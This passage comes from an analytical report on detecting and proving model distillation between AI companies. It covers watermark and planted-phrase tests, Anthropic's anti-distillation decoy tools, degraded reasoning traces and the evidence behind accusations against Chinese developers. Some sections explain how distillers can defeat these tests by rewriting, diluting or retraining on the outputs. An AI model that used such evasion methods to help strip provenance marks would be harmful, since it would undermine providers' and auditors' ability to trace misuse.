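The 2024 test works less well when the green list depends on more preceding tokens, a weakness that matters for reasoning models. The student learns a preference only for the sequences it saw in training. If the list depends on three preceding tokens rather than one, the student will rarely produce those sequences again, so the test has little to count.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, measured how much this reduces detection. The team trained 1,200 students from 24 starting models on watermarked mathematical reasoning from a DeepSeek model. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag one in a thousand models that had not trained on watermarked text. The 2024 test detected 29% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 1.3% when it depended on three.

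One method uses a small "probe" model to compare texts by calculating how the probe's parameters would have to shift to make each text more likely. The tester does this for the suspect model's replies, and for replies that the teacher model wrote under its real key and under 999 decoy keys. Most of each shift reflects the text's subject matter, so the tester removes whatever is common to 43 ordinary models. The tester then checks whether the rest of the suspect's shift resembles the real key's more than any decoy's, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the suspect was not trained on the teacher's outputs.

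This test caught 79% of the students with the one-token watermark and 45% with the three-token one. At the 45% rate, a positive result would multiply the odds of distillation by 450, taking the observer who began at 25% in the identity-slip example to more than 99%. A negative result would only lower that observer's estimate to about 16%, because the test misses more than half of distilled models.

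Chang and colleagues argue that their method mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a distiller could escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted. Their results generally fit this, but with the three-token watermark the test detected Qwen3-8B-Base only 24% of the time, even though that student scored 87% on school mathematics.

Only the provider can easily run the test, because the test requires the teacher model's replies under a thousand different keys. An independent auditor would have to ask the provider, which is also the accuser, to produce them.

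### Making the mark easier to learn

A provider can make its watermark stronger by raising the probability of green tokens further, but the teacher's replies get worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to get more effect for the same loss of quality. They use a small stand-in for the unknown student and push hardest on the tokens that it already considers likely. Each token's push is proportional to a score:

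- Green token: score = q × (1 − L)
- Any other token: score = −q × L

Here *q* is the probability the stand-in gives the token, and *L* is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. Suppose the next word could be "so" (60%), "thus" (30%) or "hence" (10%), and "so" and "hence" are green. *L* is then 0.7, and the scores are 0.18 for "so", −0.21 for "thus" and 0.03 for "hence". An ordinary green list would push "so" and "hence" equally, wasting part of the push on "hence", which the student would rarely use.

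On school mathematics problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary green list 0.09. Neither would support an accusation, since even at 0.01, one innocent model in a hundred would look as guilty. However, these p-values come from a cautious formula, p = exp(−2T(G/T − g)²). For the earlier example with 2,700 green tokens, it gives about one in 3,000, while the z-test gave two in a million.

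### Planted phrases and habits

Some planted marks are simple enough for anyone to check. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning to include a statement in the form "trigger = target". For instance, a provider might add the invented phrase "Halvorsen check = amber" to its reasoning traces. If a rival's model answered "amber" when asked what the Halvorsen check is, the only innocent explanation would be that its developer had picked up the text somewhere else. Ma and colleagues report that a few questions were enough to find the mark.

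A court or journalist could easily understand this kind of evidence. But a distiller who notices the planted phrase can delete it everywhere, and once an accuser has revealed the phrase, it is useless against the next suspect.

In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a habit planted in a teacher model passes to students trained on its replies. They instructed the teacher to end its replies with a follow-up question, such as what the user wanted the answer for. A small Qwen model trained on these replies ended 99.6% of its own answers with a question, compared with 5.1% for a copy trained on ordinary replies. The team then trained 63 students from three model families on a Llama teacher's replies. Among students trained on replies that nearly always included a follow-up question, the Gemma students asked one 88.9% as often as the teacher, the OLMo students 80.9%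 and the Qwen students 45.2%.

But the habit has the same weakness as evidence that writing style has. Many developers might independently train their assistants to ask follow-up questions, and without a secret key nobody can calculate how often a model would do it without distillation. Yang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using students that had not yet been trained as assistants, but a commercial model under suspicion would already have had plenty of that training.

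The table compares the tests on the points that matter to an accused company and to the provider's customers.

| Test | Teacher and students | False alarms | Cost to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity (Sander and colleagues) | One Llama teacher, mainly one Llama student | Innocent models gave p-values close to those that chance predicts | Students averaged the same on four tests, though all scored poorly |
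| Fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues) | Tests on mathematics, dialogue and programming | At most the stated p-value, in theory | Grows with the strength of the mark |
| Planted statement (Ma and colleagues) | Several student models | Essentially none | Little or none for the teacher's accuracy |
| Follow-up questions (Yang and colleagues) | Llama teacher with 70 billion parameters, students with about 1 billion | Depends on how often other assistants ask questions | 20 users rated the replies within 0.22 of a rating step of normal ones |
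| Basins (Chang and colleagues) | Four teachers, 24 student models of up to 8.2 billion parameters | None of 50 students trained on unmarked text failed | None in theory, since the default watermark doesn't change word probabilities |

### The watermarks already in use

Google has watermarked Gemini's text with its SynthID system since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* announced a version of the same method for Claude in August 2026. The announcement gives the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text, as the reason and doesn't mention distillation. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 watermarked Claude models, including several released long before August.

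When a model has several good candidates for the next word, it normally chooses among them with a random number. SynthID derives that number from the secret key and the preceding words. Each word comes up as often as before, unlike in a scheme that favours a list of green words, but somebody with the key can check whether the choices fit it. Google showed watermarked replies to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings.

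Training on text watermarked with this method is probably detectable too. Chang and colleagues trained 50 student models on SynthID text for each version of the watermark, and their test identified 78% of those trained on the three-token version. Anthropic hasn't said whether it tests other companies' models for its watermark.

Claude's watermark is weakest in the text that distillers seem to want most. Alibaba's alleged campaign concentrated on programming, and Anthropic explains that code carries less of the watermark than prose because the watermark can't be applied where only one word is right. The explanations between pieces of code should carry more. A distiller who used Claude only to grade answers would receive almost no watermarked text, since a score such as 7 out of 10 is too short to hold a pattern.

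A positive test also wouldn't show how the text reached the student, which might have trained on one of the public datasets of Claude's reasoning that Qian found. Accidental contamination from web pages is a less likely explanation, because Chang and colleagues found no signal when 10% or less of the students' training examples carried the mark. But the 2024 test can detect smaller shares if the student's weights are available.

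Alder could narrow this down by using a separate key for the 400 suspicious accounts. A match with that key in Birch's model would show that Birch had trained on replies sent to those accounts. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat, which appears to rule out this method for Claude. The promise protects honest customers, who might reasonably object if their provider could recognise everything they had published with its help.

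### Decoys and degraded replies

Some countermeasures are meant to spoil the training data rather than provide proof. The best evidence that a provider has built one comes from the readable source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which the company published by mistake on 30 March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the leak the next day, and a spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine and blamed human error, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

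The programmer alex000kim (2026) read the code for Claude Code and found a setting named for anti-distillation. When it is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's servers to add decoy tools to the instructions that Claude receives. Tools are functions that Claude can call, such as one that reads a file. A rival that trained a model on recorded Claude Code traffic would also teach that model about tools that don't exist. Trend Micro, a security company, describes the same mechanism.

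The code shows Anthropic built the decoys, but not how often it used them or whether they worked. Anthropic could switch them on and off remotely, and they applied only to some ways of using the product. alex000kim thought a determined distiller could get around them within about an hour of reading the code, and that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal. If a rival's model tried to call one of the decoy tools by name, that would be evidence that it was trained on Anthropic's outputs, much as a planted phrase would be. Anthropic hasn't reported such a case.

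Trace rewriting does more damage. Ma and colleagues had a model rewrite reasoning traces so that the answers stayed correct but the steps made poor training data for a student model. Students trained on the rewritten traces lost up to 61.3% of their accuracy, and the more capable students lost more. The researchers assumed that the student learned from a single teacher, so if a company mixed several teachers' outputs, its student would presumably lose less accuracy.

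The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise altering replies to suspected distillers, also to make distillation less useful, but they report that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Those checks would probably catch crude changes, such as wrong answers to arithmetic problems. A rewritten trace with the right answer at the end would be much harder to notice, though a distiller might become suspicious if its own model stopped improving.

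### What honest users lose

Watermarks can cause trouble for a model's users even when they don't affect quality. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who have Claude tidy or translate their own drafts could produce documents that carry an AI mark. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but concedes that a translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A press officer who wrote a statement in German and had Claude translate it into English would therefore have trouble proving who wrote it. Most people can't check their own text either, because Anthropic offers its detector only to some businesses and to organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers.

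Altered replies are more serious, because honest customers whom a detector flags by mistake would also get them. Ma and colleagues measured whether the teacher's final answers stayed correct, but people also read a model's reasoning to check an answer or learn from it. Reasoning designed to teach a model badly could also teach a person badly.

People could also believe planted statements and repeat them. A student who copied the Halvorsen check into an essay would only be embarrassed, but a false drug interaction could hurt someone. A provider that plants anything should choose nonsense that nobody would act on.

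A watermark is the least harmful of these methods because it adds no false information to the replies. A provider that wants evidence has little reason to also damage its replies, and doing so might warn the distiller that the provider is watching.

### What weakens the tests

Mixing watermarked replies with other training text weakens the bias that the student learns. In the z-test, a bias ten times smaller needs a hundred times as much text for the same result. If only 25.2% of tokens were green instead of 27%, the provider would need a million tokens rather than 10,000 to reach a z of 4.6. Chang and colleagues' method caught over 90% of students when at least three-quarters of their training examples were watermarked, but did no better than chance when a tenth or less were. A large developer's share of watermarked examples could easily fall below a tenth, especially if it learned from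 several rivals.

**Rewriting.** A distiller can have another model rephrase the replies before training on them. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this removed word-level watermarks and left the useful knowledge intact. According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove a watermark, but a complete rewrite will. Rewriting costs money and can introduce errors, though a company that has collected tens of millions of replies can presumably afford it. The company would also have to use a model that doesn't add its own watermark. Anthropic claims that Zhipu had Claude clean up Claude's own reasoning, and text cleaned that way today would carry a new watermark.

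Most developers keep training a model after it has learned from a teacher. Sander and colleagues tested a student using its weights, and further training on text written by people raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. When Chang and colleagues could read only the student's replies, further training on examples of general reasoning reduced detection to chance, but reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. With both the weights and the original training text, they could still detect at least 92% of the retrained students at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of innocent models.

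The student models in that study had learned from mathematical reasoning. When the team questioned 100 of them about programming instead, its method detected between 5% and 12%, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A provider therefore has to guess what a rival copied, and finding no sign of copying in one subject doesn't rule it out in another.

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their main models, so anyone with the key and enough computing power can run the stronger tests on them. A model is harder to test if its developer sells access without publishing the weights, and outsiders can't test a model that its developer uses only internally.

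### Whether any accusation has rested on one

No public accusation of distillation appears to have relied on a watermark or a planted phrase. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have cited logs, account data and prompts. The US agencies published conclusions without the supporting evidence. Discussing claims that companies distil their competitors' models, Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the parties "lack statistically grounded methods to evidence such assertions".

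For Anthropic, the reason is partly that the exchanges counted in its February and September reports date from July 2026 or earlier, before it began watermarking Claude's text. Kimi K3 also came out in July, so testing it for Claude's watermark would be pointless. Such a test could only catch models trained on Claude's replies collected from August onwards.

Google was already watermarking Gemini's text when somebody tried to extract Gemini's reasoning, but its report on that campaign relied on the prompts as evidence. Google may never have tested a rival's model for its watermark, or it may have done so without publishing the results.

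## How far accusations can be trusted when the evidence is private

No accuser has relied on a watermark, so outsiders have to judge these cases by what the accusers choose to publish. The table sorts the main accusations by the four links of proof. "Asserted" means the accuser makes the claim without explaining how it knows. "Described" means the accuser gives figures or names the kind of evidence. "Checkable" would mean an outsider could test the claim against public material.

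| Accusation | Querying | Identity | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on DeepSeek, 2025–26 | Described, without figures | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted in general terms |
| Google on Gemini, February 2026 | Described | Not claimed | Suspected aim only | Not claimed |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Described | Described | Asserted | Asserted |
| Anthropic on Alibaba, June 2026 | Described | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted, mostly as a forecast |
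| Anthropic, September 2026 | Described | Described | Described for SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu; asserted for Alibaba | Asserted |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Described, with rough totals | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |

Nothing in the table is checkable, although anyone can download DeepSeek's and Moonshot's main models and look for traces of a teacher.

Some accused companies have published better evidence of distillation than their accusers have. Alibaba researchers wrote in an April 2025 paper, according to The Straits Times, that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the replies and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Because the people who did the training wrote the paper, it establishes who queried OpenAI's models and that they trained on the replies. It doesn't confirm Anthropic's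 claim about Claude and the much later Qwen 3.5 to 3.7, but it shows that Alibaba was willing to train on an American company's outputs.

### From company claim to government finding

Government statements could support the companies' accusations if officials had checked the companies' evidence or had some of their own. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the first such statement on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in Uren, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). He named no company. Anthropic had published a figure of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts two months earlier, so the phrase may not reflect anything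 the government itself had found.

The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable that did name companies. According to Collins, in *‘Extraction and distillation’*, they were DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three that Anthropic had accused in February. In the cable, the department told diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments, warn them about using distilled models and "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". The department also complained formally to Beijing.

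Officials may have seen Anthropic's logs or had separate intelligence, but an outsider can't treat Anthropic's report, the memorandum and the cable as three separate pieces of evidence. If all three rest on the same logs, a mistake in the logs would appear in each of them. A foreign minister who heard the mistaken claim from an American ambassador would probably give it more weight than the same claim in a company's blog post.

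### What the agencies' advisory adds

The NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A on 8 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the advisory explains how distillation works, lists warning signs and tactics, and recommends defences. It is meant to guide companies that run AI models, so the agencies had little need to prove their case in it. The pages on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain one footnote, which cites DeepSeek's own technical report.

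The agencies hedge on one point, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the scale that US intelligence analysts use, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, though the agencies don't say whether they were using that scale. Being aware of the practice is also much less than directing or even approving it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises the agencies as saying that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice, which goes further than what they wrote. The agencies don't qualify their claims that the companies trained on the outputs, though outsiders have more reason to doubt those claims.

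Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the detail about each company unusually specific. That makes the claims easier to test, and some of them do badly.

- The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. At most three of them were available when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.
- They date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025.
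- They list 18 models that Moonshot used, including both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google model.
- Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on.

The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 could be true, but Moonshot had only about five weeks to do it. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. The data could have gone into only the last stages of K3's training.

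These mistakes make the advisory less reliable, but they are also a weak sign that the agencies had their own sources. OpenAI never sold a "GPT-4 Nano", and a list copied from its logs would presumably use its product names. The lists may instead come from Chinese engineers' messages or documents, or from careless summaries of them. One list of what DeepSeek wanted includes "API rule-driven tasks" and "Coach/assistant capabilities", which read like translated headings from an internal spreadsheet.

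Some of the content also goes beyond what any one provider could see. The agencies accuse StepFun, a Shanghai developer that Anthropic didn't name in February or September, and they describe how each company used several American providers' models. They also report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies could have compiled some of this from several providers' reports, but the switching systems run on the distillers' side.

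Other details probably came from Anthropic. The agencies write that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product, which Anthropic could have seen in its own traffic. CyberScoop's summary of Moonshot's targets (agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, computer vision) closely matches Anthropic's February list. The agencies most likely combined company reports with some intelligence of their own. They could have marked which claims came from which without exposing a source, which would have made the advisory much stronger evidence.

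The agencies write that distillation is the "core" of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement" to it. They infer this from the sophistication and scale of the campaigns, which they put at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Ten billion well-chosen tokens could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training. But the total is as consistent with distillation being a useful supplement as with it being the core, and only the accused companies could run the experiments needed to find out which it is.

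The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek states in its technical report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, so many people who quoted it were more misleading than DeepSeek was. The distilled data may also have cost little. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1's output, 5 billion tokens would cost $300,000, about 5% of the published figure. The agencies' criticism is stronger if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, but they give no estimate of that.

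### The replies from China

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander" in April. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). A government would probably answer this way whether or not the accusations were true, so these denials carry little weight. They also don't explain who was running the 24,000 accounts.

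Chinese officials were more accommodating in private, according to an American official cited by The Straits Times. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Chen and Zhang, writing for the state-run Global Times, quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime. Tian accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and argues that Chinese companies have advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. He also says that distillation is widespread, which nobody disputes. His claim about lawful data is as hard to check as Anthropic's accusation, and Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later. He calls for international rules that separate legitimate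 innovation from malicious infringement, which would help both sides.

DeepSeek answered *Nature*'s reviewers at length about R1. Moonshot's reply was much narrower. It credited K3's gains to the model's architecture, which disputes the effect of Claude's replies but doesn't deny that Moonshot collected them. Alibaba didn't answer the Global Times before the newspaper published its June article, although a state newspaper hostile to the accusation would have been an easy place to deny it. Silence is weak evidence, though, because a company whose engineers may have used Claude without permission has good reason to say nothing until it has found out whether they did.

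Private evidence also makes it hard for the accused to defend themselves. Anthropic hasn't published the accounts it attributes to Alibaba, so Alibaba's lawyers can't tell from the public report whether the accounts belonged to staff, a contractor, or a reseller with Alibaba as a customer. An innocent company could do little more than issue the same general denial that a guilty one would.

Western critics mostly question whether distillation matters much or whether the accusers have a right to complain. Few deny that the campaigns happened. Uren mocks the American government's response as "governmental fist-shaking" but accepts the accusations, partly because of China's 20-year record of taking foreign technology. That record makes the accusations slightly more likely to be true, but much of it concerns state-backed hacking and pressure on foreign investors, which is poor evidence about whether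 a private company such as Moonshot bought access under false names.

### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip sales to China, and Uren notes that leading AI companies have lobbied for stronger controls. Supporters of the controls can also use distillation to explain why Chinese models kept improving despite them. But an interest in chip controls doesn't give companies a reason to make the most extreme claims. If copying were the core of Chinese AI development, restricting chips would matter less, so someone lobbying for the controls would do better to claim that distillation helps Chinese companies but still requires a lot of computing power.

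A government can also have reasons to say less than it knows. Uren was disappointed that the April memorandum didn't mention chips, and suspected that the White House was avoiding a quarrel before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fear that imitations will undercut them on price and take their customers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. An accusation that makes foreign governments wary of Kimi could therefore be worth money to Anthropic even if it were exaggerated. It could also help Kimi, since a buyer who hears that Kimi learned much of what Claude can do, and costs far less, may well decide that it is a bargain.

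Anthropic's accusations could help it sell shares. By late November Reuters was printing a Nasdaq stock code next to the company's name, as in *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, Boursorama's translated version of a Reuters report. Investors want to know whether cheaper rivals can catch up, so it helps to tell them that the rivals depend on copying and that new safeguards are stopping it. But admitting that a rival took 151 million replies in three months would not reassure them, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. Alibaba and Zhipu are also listed, so they have similar reasons to deny the accusations and face similar risks if a denial is false.

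These interests explain why the companies publicise the campaigns, but they don't explain the details as well. Google has the same commercial interests as Anthropic, yet it didn't name anyone. OpenAI described the July attempts on its models as "not necessarily successful", and Anthropic admitted that Alibaba had quickly replaced nearly 5,000 banned accounts. Companies inventing a case would probably have named the accused and left out these admissions. The counts of exchanges and accounts deserve a fair amount of trust, because a provider can measure them directly. Claims about how much the accused gained deserve much less, because providers can't measure the gains, which also matter most to lawmakers and investors.

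### Whether secrecy is justified

Providers can give good reasons for withholding their logs. Customers' requests contain private information, and in the Moonshot and DeepSeek cases many came from people who didn't know they were using Claude. Publishing those requests would harm them. These reasons don't apply to prompts that a distiller's own script produced, such as 50,000 mathematics problems in one template. Anthropic published an approximation of one such prompt in February, and it could release a thousand real ones without exposing anyone. In September it described some users' requests in detail, including the camera records from Chengdu, which intruded on privacy more than publishing a template would.

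Protecting detection methods is a stronger reason to keep evidence private. If Anthropic revealed which piece of metadata had matched Moonshot's staff, Moonshot could remove it the same day. But this reason weakens as the evidence ages. OpenAI has presumably changed its detection methods since autumn 2024, so it could probably publish account totals, dates and sample prompts from the episode Microsoft reportedly noticed then, though it still hasn't.

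Intelligence agencies have the best case for keeping evidence private, since an informant inside a Chinese laboratory could go to prison if exposed. But they can protect the informant and still state how confident they are in each claim and whether an AI provider supplied it.

### What governments have done with the claims

Secrecy matters more when a government uses the evidence to punish someone. So far, the American measures that depend on proof of distillation have not taken effect, and the measure that has taken effect doesn't require it.

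| Measure | Status | Depends on proof of distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection by late July | Yes, the government would publish a list of offenders |
| Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it | Threatened in July; no additions over distillation by 15 October | Yes, if distillation is the reason |
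| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed | No, it bars the Pentagon from using named developers' models |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced on 1 October | No, it would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced on 22 October | No, a standards agency would help define "distillation attacks" |
| Rule on overseas computing | In force since 19 November | No, it depends on where a company has its headquarters |

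Zhou (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026) describes the status of the Entity List, the defence bill and the FIREWALL Act. A month later, Hansen (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the model-theft bill and the government to use the Entity List. No American provider appears to have sued any of the accused Chinese companies. SenseTime and Zhipu were already on the Entity List for other reasons, so a new listing would change little for them.

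The model-theft bill would rely most directly on private evidence. Experts quoted in the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) worry that the bill's public list of offenders could rest on AI companies' disclosures, without independent verification. They want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. They also object that the bill relies on breaches of terms of service, which each company writes and can change at any time. They propose a narrower test that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction.

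Both proposals seem sensible. Under the narrower test, a university team that collected 10,000 replies under its own name would be safe even if it broke OpenAI's terms. A public summary would force officials to check their claims against dates and product names before publishing, which would have caught several of the advisory's mistakes.

Even the definition of a distillation attack is unsettled. Hansen describes distillation as something a company does "using false accounts", which would exclude Anthropic's ordinary distillation of its own models. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An agreed standard would at least let outsiders compare providers'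 figures.

The Senate's defence bill could also create a problem of proof for American companies. According to Zhou, section 1651 covers models substantially derived from restricted Chinese ones, including by distillation. An American contractor might then have to prove that its model did not learn from Qwen, which would be as hard as it is for Moonshot to prove that Kimi didn't learn from Claude.

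### What would let outsiders judge

A provider could let an independent auditor examine its records under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of the 3,500 accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's busiest day at random, checks the evidence for each, and finds no mistakes. If 1% of the accounts were wrongly attributed, the chance that the sample would include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%. The provider could also mix in unlabelled accounts that belong to a known benchmarking company, to see whether its method wrongly attributes them to Alibaba.

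An audit could establish whether the querying happened, and help considerably in identifying who did it, without publishing any customer's text. It normally couldn't establish whether the outputs were used to train a model. The SenseTime case is an exception, because an auditor could examine the training software that Claude allegedly wrote and the training runs it allegedly monitored.

A provider could publish some of the prompts from a campaign, along with Claude's replies. Researchers could then test whether an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 assigns those replies a higher probability than comparable models do. Chen and Du ran roughly this test in the laboratory. K3 came out before any such publication, so Moonshot couldn't explain a match by saying K3 had been trained on the published samples. The test would still face all the problems of commercial scale, and the provider could bias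 it by choosing samples that favor its case, so an auditor should pick them at random.

**Access to the accused company's files.** In the invented case, Birch could try to clear itself by letting an auditor search its training data for Alder's replies. Neither company would need to show the other its files, because each could turn its text into hashes, short codes that match only when the text is identical, and the auditor would compare the codes. Many matches would be close to proof that Birch used the replies. Finding none would prove much less, because Birch could withhold files, and rewriting a reply changes its code.

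Chinese companies have little reason to open their files to an American auditor. The Chinese internet regulator, which questioned the seven companies that Anthropic accused in September, could presumably demand those files. If it published its findings, Western readers would probably doubt a conclusion that the companies were innocent, but they would have good reason to believe a conclusion that they were guilty.

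Musk's one-word admission about xAI, made under oath, is still better evidence of use than anything in the advisory. The House committee on China has recommended referring distillation cases to the Justice Department, and a prosecution would bring out more evidence than a press release. Prosecutors would have to persuade a grand jury, and an indictment usually sets out names, dates and accounts. Few Chinese executives would appear in court, though Uren mentions a suspected Chinese hacker who was arrested on holiday in Italy and later extradited to the United States. It would be unfair if a junior engineer arrested while travelling had to answer for a company's policy.

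Without testimony, outsiders have to rely on anonymous insiders. According to Boursorama, one person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that it had become harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that Moonshot had started taking data from Google's and Meta's. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays the same claim. The claim fits Anthropic's October warning, reported by Zhou, that distillers would move to less protected services if only some companies strengthened their defences. But the source may have read that warning, so the match may not be independent support for the claim.

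This claim could be tested in a way that the earlier ones couldn't. Google already watermarks Gemini's text, and Moonshot has yet to release its next flagship model, Kimi K4. A different person familiar with the company told Reuters that the release could slip to about the middle of 2027. If Moonshot trains K4 on enough of Gemini's replies without rewriting them, Google should be able to detect its watermark in the model.

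## Teacher models that run on the distiller's own computers

Google could look for its watermark in Kimi K4 because Gemini's replies come from Google's servers, which add the watermark and can log the request. A distiller avoids both the watermark and the logging by running an open-weight teacher on its own computers. Google also publishes open-weight models, called Gemma, and if Moonshot trained K4 on Gemma's replies, Google would have no record of the requests.

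### What disappears with the account

The chip company NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, and NVIDIA (2026) explains how to run one of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The user loads the model onto a server with, for example, eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The user's software sends its requests to "localhost", a computer's name for itself. The software requires an API key, so the instructions use the placeholder "EMPTY". Because the requests don't go to NVIDIA, the company has no account to close, payment card to trace or prompts to compare.

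The distiller also gets better training material, because open-weight reasoning models show their reasoning traces in full, as Interconnects points out. Whoever runs the model can read the probability it gives to every possible next token, which white-box distillation requires.

Those probabilities make on-policy distillation much easier. The student writes its own attempt at a problem, and the teacher then judges every token of it. In the usual form, training reduces this quantity at each step:

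D = Σ p_S(v) × ln(p_S(v) ÷ p_T(v)), summed over every possible next token v

Here p_S is the student's probability for the token and p_T is the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =" and gives "56" a probability of 70% and "54" a probability of 30%, while the teacher gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. D is then about 1.46. D is zero where the two models agree, so training concentrates on the mistake. A distiller who asks a closed model to grade a whole 2,000-token answer might get only one number back.

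NVIDIA used this method in the last stages of Nemotron's training. According to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the company trained several specialist teacher models and merged their skills into one student model.

### Where the teacher can run

The simplest case is a model downloaded from another company, perhaps in another country. The site that hosts the files may record the download, but thousands of people download popular models for many reasons, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

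A laboratory can also use its own model as the teacher. Meta trained its open Muse Glimmer models by distilling Muse Spark, a larger closed model, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). No other company has reason to complain in this case, and the teacher could be a model the laboratory has never released or mentioned.

Using a laboratory's own model as the teacher can also obscure where the knowledge originally came from. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert describes developers who use a GPT model to write a first batch of data, train a small specialist model on it, have that model produce far more data, and train a new model on the larger set. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. OpenAI's logs would contain only the first batch, which might be too small to notice.

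In the third case, the distiller rents a server and runs an open model on it. The cloud company knows who is paying, which chips they use and roughly how heavily the chips are used. It may not know what the customer is computing, because cloud companies generally promise not to look. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Assuming an eight-chip server writes 5,000 tokens a second and rents for $3 per chip per hour, generating that many would take about nine days and cost roughly $5,300. A small business running a chatbot could easily produce the same load, so the load alone reveals little.

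Some distillers don't need to rent a server, because companies such as Fireworks and Together run open models and sell access to them. These hosts receive the prompts, so they could look for the same patterns Anthropic does, but they didn't make the models and have little reason to care who distills them. Some also offer to keep no data, which is why people with private benchmarks use them, according to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*.

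### Documented cases

| Student | Teacher | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill models, DeepSeek, January 2025 | DeepSeek's own R1, with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 among the students | DeepSeek announced it |
| Avocado, Meta, December 2025 | Reportedly Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen | Leak to reporters |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA, June 2026 | Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and others | NVIDIA published a list |
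| Inkling, Thinking Machines, July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other open models | The company disclosed it |
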